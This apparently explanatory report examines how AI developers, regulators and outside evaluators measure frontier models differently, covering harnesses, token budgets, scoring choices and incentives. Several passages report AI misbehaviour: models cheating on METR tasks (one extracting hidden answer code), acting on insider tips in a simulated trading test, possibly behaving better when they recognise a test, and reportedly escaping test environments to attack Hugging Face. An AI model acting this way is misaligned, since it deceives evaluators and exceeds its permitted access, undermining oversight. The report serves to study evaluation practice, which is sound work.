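# Conflicting Performance Metrics Among AI Developers, Regulators and Auditors

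## Who oversees advanced AI and what each one measures

A performance metric is a number, grade or finding that people use to judge how well something is doing. Anyone who oversees advanced artificial intelligence (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) deals with two kinds of metric. A system metric applies to an AI model or product. Examples are the share of programming problems a model solves and how often it takes a harmful action in a test. An actor metric applies to an organisation or its staff. Examples are a company's revenue, the number of days a reviewer takes and the number of contracts an auditor renews.

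Metric misalignment is a difference between actors' metrics that leads them to incompatible conclusions or actions. Two testers may measure the same model differently and report different findings. Two organisations may also agree about the model but act differently because their funders, customers or ministers reward different results.

Developers, government bodies, and outside evaluators and auditors share oversight of advanced AI. They differ a good deal in what they can examine, and even more in what they can force others to do.

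### Developers

The developer has access to the most information, including the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces), the training data, the internal test results and the records of what went wrong. It also decides nearly everything, including which tests to run, which safeguards to add and when to release the model. Several large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of capability or risk to required safeguards, but each developer writes its own policy and can rewrite it.

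Outsiders learn much of what they know about a new model from its system card, a report the developer publishes with it. Details of how the developer reached its results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Unlike regulators, invited testers work on terms the developer sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

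### Governments

Governments often assign testing AI models and enforcing the law to different bodies. The best-known testing body, Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), described itself as "not a regulator" and as a "secondary check". It said it would not designate any system as safe and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported in August 2026 that the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still neither approves nor bans models.

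The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. Its researchers study, among other things, how far models can help with cyber attacks, how well safeguards hold, and whether a model could evade attempts to control it. Its system metrics include both capability scores and rates of bad behaviour. In an early capability result, the accuracy of the models it analysed on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In an early test of behaviour, a model acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time in a simulated trading firm that the institute's partner Apollo Research built. The institute warned that the 70% figure came from a single demonstration and does not show how often models would do this in real use.

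The institute depends on voluntary agreements for its early access to models. In September 2026, press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister confirmed the following month that testing of the latest models was under way, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on such access being permanent.

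The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and information from providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation for the others, because officials who do not know what a model can do cannot tell whether its provider is meeting its obligations. If the documents are insufficient, or if officials need to investigate an EU-wide risk, *Article 92* lets them test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. A provider that refuses access faces a fine.

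The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access can cover model weights, source code, the infrastructure hosting the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the officials' activity. After a worrying evaluation, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards or to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds on first inspection that the provider has broken the Act.

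These powers let officials inspect models and take action, but they don't specify what to measure. The July regulation's article on access includes no test or score, so an official who can see what an employee sees of a model still has to choose a system metric.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or its safeguards to find out what the model does. An auditor is also an outside organisation, but it checks the developer's claims or practices against a stated standard to find out whether the company did what it said it would. Press reports often use the two terms interchangeably.

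Outside evaluators can normally see only what the developer agrees to show them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. It narrowed the scope of its assessment and then got four days, according to figures it disclosed. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator can decline the work or publish a complaint about the conditions, but it cannot require the developer to give it more time.

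Auditors also have no settled definition of a rigorous AI audit. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none without access to the people who can explain them. Until there is a common standard, a finding of "compliant" depends heavily on who wrote the rules and how much they required.

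### An invented release

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a new model at the end of the month. Larkfield, a government institute and an auditor each examine it. Every figure below is made up.

| Organisation | System metric or finding | Actor metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | The model completes 78% of a set of programming tasks; its predecessor completed 64% | Revenue; release on schedule |
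| Government institute | In 6 of 200 simulated runs (3%), the model attacks computers outside its assignment | Findings that ministers can use; access to the next model |
| Auditor | Larkfield followed 41 of the 42 steps in its written safety policy | Report on time; contract renewed |

All three results are true, but a board deciding on the release cannot add them up because they are in different units and measure different things.

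The two numbers can also share a cause. Suppose the model scores 78% partly because it keeps trying when something blocks its way. That persistence could also lead it to access computers it wasn't authorized to use. If so, training that raises Larkfield's number will tend to raise the institute's number too, and Larkfield's engineers will see only the improvement unless somebody shows them both numbers.

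The actor metrics then affect the system metrics. Larkfield wants to keep its release date, so the institute has only four days, enough for 200 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A thousand runs with the same observed rate would have narrowed that to roughly 2% to 4%. The institute could protest, but it depends on Larkfield's goodwill for the next model. The auditor finds that Larkfield did not repeat the safety tests after a late change to the model. The policy requires the repeat but sets no pass mark, so the auditor records a minor lapse. An auditor hoping for next year's contract has little reason to look for more. Larkfield releases the model on time, without anyone having lied.

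### Harmless differences, conflicts and gaps

Different measures are often useful. A programming score and a test of safeguards should differ, just as a car's fuel economy differs from its crash rating, and an overseer with both knows more than one with only one of them. The AI Security Institute counts the freedom to choose which risks to test among the reasons for having independent evaluators. Requiring everyone to use a single metric would lose these benefits.

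Two measures conflict when they lead to incompatible actions. Suppose Larkfield adds a filter that cuts the out-of-scope attacks from 3% to 1% but also blocks some legitimate work, lowering the programming score from 78% to 71%. The institute now considers the model better, while Larkfield's sales team considers it worse. More testing will not resolve this disagreement, because both sides already have the facts right. Someone has to decide how much lost usefulness a given cut in risk is worth, and someone needs the authority to enforce that decision.

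Some risks go unmeasured. None of the three organisations in the example looked at what happens when thousands of copies of the model work together, or at how customers use it six months later. Such gaps are easy to miss because they produce no disagreement. All three reports can be reassuring even when there is a danger that none of them covers. Real overseers have such gaps too. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute said that its first agenda left out some risks and that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* cites a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that monitoring AI systems after release is far less developed than testing them beforehand.

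*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Stanford HAI, 2023), by Neel Guha and colleagues, draws an overlapping distinction between "regulatory mismatch", where a rule fails to reduce the risk it targets, and "value conflict", where it interferes with other social goals. The paper is about rules rather than measurements, but the distinction is also useful for metrics, because a conflict needs a decision about priorities, while a gap needs a new measure or at least someone responsible for looking.

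### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Most of these metrics are proxies, which stand in for something harder to observe, as exam marks do for learning. The British institute at first chose which models to test partly by the computing power used to train them, as a proxy for the risk of harmful capabilities. It said it wanted to move to more rigorous estimates. Congruence is the degree to which actions that improve a measure also advance the goal it stands for. Computing power is easy to measure, but its congruence with safety is low because a developer could use less of it and still build something dangerous.

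Proxies tend to become less reliable when people rely on them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy in 1975. In a simplified example, a central bank notices that bank deposits tend to grow before prices rise. It cannot set prices, so it limits deposits. Banks and their customers then shift to forms of credit that the limit does not cover. Deposits stay within the limit while prices keep rising, so the central bank's attempt to control prices through deposits has stopped deposits from predicting price rises.

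OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that the training data included material from several standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), according to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. A high score on such a benchmark may reflect skill or earlier exposure to the questions. The essay also cites Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the vehicle's performance until the test was over.

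In an ordinary evaluation the model's weights stay fixed, so the essay's claim that AI models adapt to a test while taking it seems too strong, as does its claim that every metric inevitably decays. Metrics decay when a developer later trains on similar problems or keeps whichever version scored best, so the speed of decay depends on how much the developer knows about the test. That is why the British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential. Confidentiality may not solve the separate problem of a model that recognises a test and behaves better for its duration. It also prevents other evaluators from checking the test or comparing it with their own.

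### Principals and agents

Many actor metrics come from what economists call a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts with some independence.) The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and wants some things that the principal does not. The principal cannot watch everything, so it bases pay, promotions and renewals on what it can count. These metrics are therefore proxies for good work, and Goodhart's law applies to them too.

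Much of AI oversight works by delegation. Voters delegate to a government, which delegates to an institute, and a company's board delegates to its engineers. An auditor's position is difficult because the company that hires it can measure punctuality and cost, while the public that relies on its report wants thoroughness but mostly cannot observe it.

An evaluator can refuse fees and still need something from the company it evaluates. METR, a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR said in the same disclosure that it otherwise takes no payment from those companies or their employees, and that it controls its own research methods, as NPR reported. None of this is evidence that METR has softened a finding.

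### Oversight in late 2026

In the United States, the federal government's testing of AI models is largely voluntary for developers. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which national security agencies could see the models most capable of cyber attacks before release. It gave the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until it is published, outsiders cannot tell whether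 American officials measure the same things as anyone else.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, is part of NIST. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the budget of the British institute's American equivalent at $10 million a year, less than a sixth of what the British institute spends.

In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy and must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force has told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Under the voluntary White House Accord, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials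 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects it to compel them to provide testimony and documents.

Britain has the stronger laboratory but, so far, no matching legal power. Ministers promised in October to look at reporting rules for serious AI incidents and at stronger legal protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Of the three authorities, only the European Commission can demand to test a general-purpose model and, if it finds a breach of the AI Act, keep the model off the market.

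## Why evaluators give the same model different scores

Two competent evaluators with full access to the same model can make reasonable choices and still publish very different scores. They may choose different claims to check, tasks, computing budgets and harnesses (the prompts, tools, memory and control software used to run the model on the test). They may also differ on whether to leave the model's safeguards on, what counts as a success, and how to combine many runs into one score.

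METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. If a model's 50% time horizon is two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish them much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the model to a harness, tries it on a small set of practice tasks, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next it runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total, with limits on time and tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each run. Software and human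 reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the reviewers re-score them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The work takes at least one to two weeks, and another evaluator could reasonably do almost any part of it differently.

### What the evaluator wants to know

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes three kinds of claim that an evaluation might test and recommends a different setup for each.

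Some evaluations are meant to support claims about a model's capability under strong elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most the model can do. If a government wants to know whether a model could carry out a complex cyber attack, for example, the evaluator should give it the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably use. If a clumsy setup stops the model halfway, a better-equipped user might still succeed despite the low score.

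In a controlled comparison, an evaluator tests several models under the same conditions to find out which does better. The evaluator fixes the tasks, scoring and budget, and uses either one harness for every model or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. An evaluator who spent a month tuning the tools for one model and a day on another could not tell whether the models or the tuning caused the difference in scores. But a shared harness may lack something that a particular model needs, so it can understate what that model can do.

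To test a claim about safeguard robustness, the evaluator leaves the safeguards on and tries to defeat them. The attack has to match the attacker named in the claim. A few simple prompts can show that the safeguards stop casual misuse, but they are weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an expert with time and money. OpenAI adds that giving the attacker an unrealistically large budget can overstate the danger.

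Testing a model with and without its safeguards can give opposite impressions of it. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, so evaluators who want to measure capability sometimes test a version with its safeguards reduced or switched off. The results may look alarming, while tests of the released product look reassuring. Regulators will overestimate the risk from ordinary use if they judge it by the alarming result, and will be unprepared for a safeguard failure if they take the reassuring one as proof that the model lacks the skill.

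OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. Its playbook suggests Codex CLI, OpenAI's own open-source coding harness, as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents, and a rival could fairly ask whether that favors OpenAI's models. But the playbook's advice does not always make OpenAI look good, because the strong elicitation it recommends also raises a model's scores for dangerous capabilities. More importantly, the playbook does not settle how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, such as how often it attacks computers outside its assignment. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that the choice of harness may affect those tests too.

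### The tasks

METR (2026) revised the tasks behind its time horizons in January. It increased the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, each estimate shifted somewhat, although the models had not changed. METR also switched to new testing software at the same time, so the task revisions may not explain the whole shift.

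Even 31 long tasks are a small sample, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, evaluators can tell that its time horizon is long but can't measure its length.

Two evaluators may also get different results from tasks of the same length because the tasks involve different kinds of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a computer can check. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A two-hour horizon on these tasks therefore doesn't mean a model can do any office task that takes a person two hours.

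The same task can measure different things depending on what the model can access while working on it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The agents could use the web in early runs, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. If they had left it on, they would have measured how well the models find an answer online.

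### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends partly on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. In long sessions it uses compaction, which condenses earlier material so that the model can keep using it.

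Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its scores also vary with reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
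| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score in the Standard harness but had almost no effect in the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

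OpenAI had described a likely cause in July, when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

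OpenAI, which ran this experiment on its own model, argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products do. That is a good argument if the aim is to predict what customers will get. ARC Prize instead wants to compare models from different companies through one interface, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results with labels.

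The labels matter because people compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain is 92.1 percentage points. In the Standard harness alone, Astra beat Sol by 54.9 points, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37.2 points come from moving Astra to a different harness.

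Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). A single pair of scores cannot show how much of that gap is due to chance, because models do not behave identically each time. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten unchanged repeats on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

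Liu and Han therefore compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses and found no harness that was consistently best. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. A few combinations did show real effects, in opposite directions. With one Qwen model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other harnesses on the hard tasks.

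METR had a similar result earlier in the year. People had asked whether its general-purpose harnesses held models back, so METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the coding products their developers had built for them. Neither product beat METR's usual harnesses.

Memory may be one reason for the contrast with ARC-AGI-3. None of Liu and Han's harnesses simply discards the oldest part of the record, and a coding agent can reread the files it has changed, whereas a model that loses its theory of a puzzle game has to work it out again. The type of task does seem to matter. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The value was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, but only 0.151 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web.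 The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577.

Harnesses that produce similar scores can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports pass rates 0 to 8 points apart but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Under a tight token limit, a harness that uses more tokens may run out before the model has finished.

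### The budget

A limit on tokens ends a run even if the model is still making progress. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated cyber attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

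On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones do, so the upward trend in time horizons for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Two evaluators who use different limits could therefore disagree about how quickly AI is improving as well as how capable it is now.

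OpenAI's playbook cites another AISI result, from longer simulated attacks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so AISI had found only a minimum for what the model could do. The playbook does not specify whether the 59% is relative or in percentage points. If a model started at 20%, a relative gain would take it to about 32%, while a gain of 59 points would take it to 79%.

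Evaluators set budgets in different units. In earlier cyber tests, the AI Security Institute limited the number of tokens, while the security company Irregular limited the number of exchanges in a run, called turns. A model that writes a lot in each turn would get more computing under Irregular's rule. Both evaluators found that larger budgets led to more successes.

A bigger token budget does not always raise scores, and it can make a measure unreliable. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model AISI examined levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, removing the token limit on AISI's cyber tasks would push success rates so high that researchers could no longer calculate time horizons reliably.

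The right budget depends on whose behaviour the evaluator wants to predict. If each attempt costs $200 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $4,000 on average. A small business would look for a better tool, while a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars might willingly pay that. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success for this reason.

### What counts as a success

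Models sometimes pass a test by cheating. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's 50% time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut that doesn't show the tested ability. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

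| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained that the first value puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last value is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

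A hypothetical example shows how the same results can produce such different horizons. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at tasks that take a person one hour. It succeeds without cheating 7 times, fails twice and cheats once. It also makes 10 attempts at eight-hour tasks, where it succeeds without cheating twice, fails 4 times and cheats 4 times.

| Treatment of cheating | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks | All runs | 50% time horizon |
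|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2.2 hours |
| Exclude | 7 of 9 (78%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3.8 hours |
| Count as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18.9 hours |

The last column comes from a simplified version of METR's curve, which assumes that the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same amount whenever the task length doubles. If cheating counts as failure, the log odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 at one hour and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 at eight hours. That is a fall of 2.233 over three doublings, or about 0.744 per doubling. A 50% chance of success corresponds to log odds of zero, which the curve reaches 0.847/0.744 = 1.14 doublings after one hour, at a task length of 2^1.14, or about 2.2, hours.

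Counting cheating as success raises the overall pass rate from 45% to 70%, but it makes the time horizon more than eight times as long. Most of the cheating happened on the long tasks, so counting it makes the chance of success appear to fall only slowly as tasks get longer. The estimated chance does not drop to 50% until tasks take 18.9 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the test. Excluding the cheating leaves only six runs on long tasks, too few for a precise estimate. METR had the same problem with Sol, because excluding cheating left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

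Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scorer, which may interest someone worried about an AI agent that will do anything to reach its goal. That person would also want to know that the model cheated in 5 of 20 runs, which none of the three pass rates shows.

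METR believes that the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can also affect how often a model cheats, and reviewers can re-score only the cheating they find. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### From many runs to one number

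Evaluators who agree on the result of every run can still publish different summaries. The Decoder reported a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would care more about the 80% figure, and might want a success rate well above that. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

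Evaluators also choose whether to report the average result or the best of several attempts. A model with a 50% chance on every task would solve about 98% of them at least once in six tries. Real success rates vary from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average is near 50%, but counting its best attempt at each task would raise its score only to about two-thirds.

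The curve itself adds some uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, even though the models' performance on the tasks had not changed. Writing for METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

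### Errors, chance and different questions

Some differences between scores come from mistakes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that two harnesses gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt part of the software with its own version of Node and the grader then crashed. Liu and Han cite a worse case, in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Once an evaluator fixes such a fault, nobody has a reason to keep using the old score to measure the model.

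Other differences may be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by 0.267 on a customer-service test. The test had only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks. The paper puts the noise from running each task once at 0.133, or two tasks. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, researchers would detect a true gap of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. More runs or more tasks can settle such disagreements.

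Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it relied on the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it also kept its private reasoning and used compaction. More runs will not reconcile these scores, because both are correct for the conditions tested and conflict only when someone leaves those conditions out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and avoided comparing numbers between papers when differences in method meant they were estimating different quantities.

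Which score to use depends on the decision. A company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own settings should use the 99.9%. An official comparing several developers' models should use the 62.7% or, better, results from several shared harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several harnesses to judge the underlying model, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the harness. An official looking for dangerous abilities should generally use the higher score, because an attacker can choose the better harness.

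Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that when evaluators with different approaches disagree, they can discover vague definitions and the limits of their findings. In AISI's cyber results, for example, two hours is a sound estimate of the leading models' 80% time horizon with 2.5 million tokens, but it would be badly wrong as an estimate of what those models can do for someone willing to pay for 50 million.

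## How the measures that organisations are judged by steer their effort

The measures that an organisation is judged by affect which work its staff do and how thoroughly they do it. For example, an evaluator who knows that a larger token budget would give a better answer may still use a smaller one because the client wants the report on Friday. Company filings and laws document some of what developers, regulators and auditors reward. Staff and reporters have described other pressures, and the rest is inferred from who pays whom.

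### What developers reward

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so outsiders can now see many of the measures it uses to track its performance. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that revenue per employee reached $6.6 million a year and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount of code is a weak proxy for staff output, since useful software does not necessarily grow at the same rate. These figures are results rather than targets, but investors will watch how they change.

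The filing also shows why release dates matter. *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that model versions released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Some customers would have kept using the older model if a release had been late, so the delay would have cost Anthropic less than the full 80%. Still, a company that earns this much from its newest products has a strong reason to release the next one on time.

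The New York Times reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The employees, who spoke anonymously, called the exchange part of a pattern, and the newspaper saw messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and had slowed some of its development.

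Deadlines don't always win. Anthropic's filing reveals that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express reported.

The evidence on benchmark rank is indirect. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some of today's evaluation practices grew out of efforts to market new models, for example with coding and maths tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared badly with rivals in practical use. Rank therefore probably matters to developers because it helps them sell. Neither source shows that any developer pays its staff for benchmark rank.

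Much of what developers pay their staff depends on the value of the company. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million that year, including $13.3 million in share awards and options and $654,167 in salary, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At the end of the year he held 1.7 million share units that had not yet vested (become his to keep), worth about $30 million. At the $74 listing price that Mint mentions, the same number of shares would be worth about $127 million.

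Amodei's share units vest with time and only if the public offering goes ahead, and Financial Express lists no safety condition. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a pay target for safety, though other companies, such as Microsoft or SpaceXAI, may differ. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior safety job, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Whoever holds that job may have to argue for delaying a product while owning shares whose value depends on it. Equity gives staff some reason to care about safety, because a disaster could ruin the company, but much less reason to care about harm to outsiders that the company will never have to pay for.

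OpenAI pays outsiders for finding security flaws in its software. It pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product, and up to $172,000 including bonuses for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). It pays more for reports that include a reliable demonstration of the flaw.

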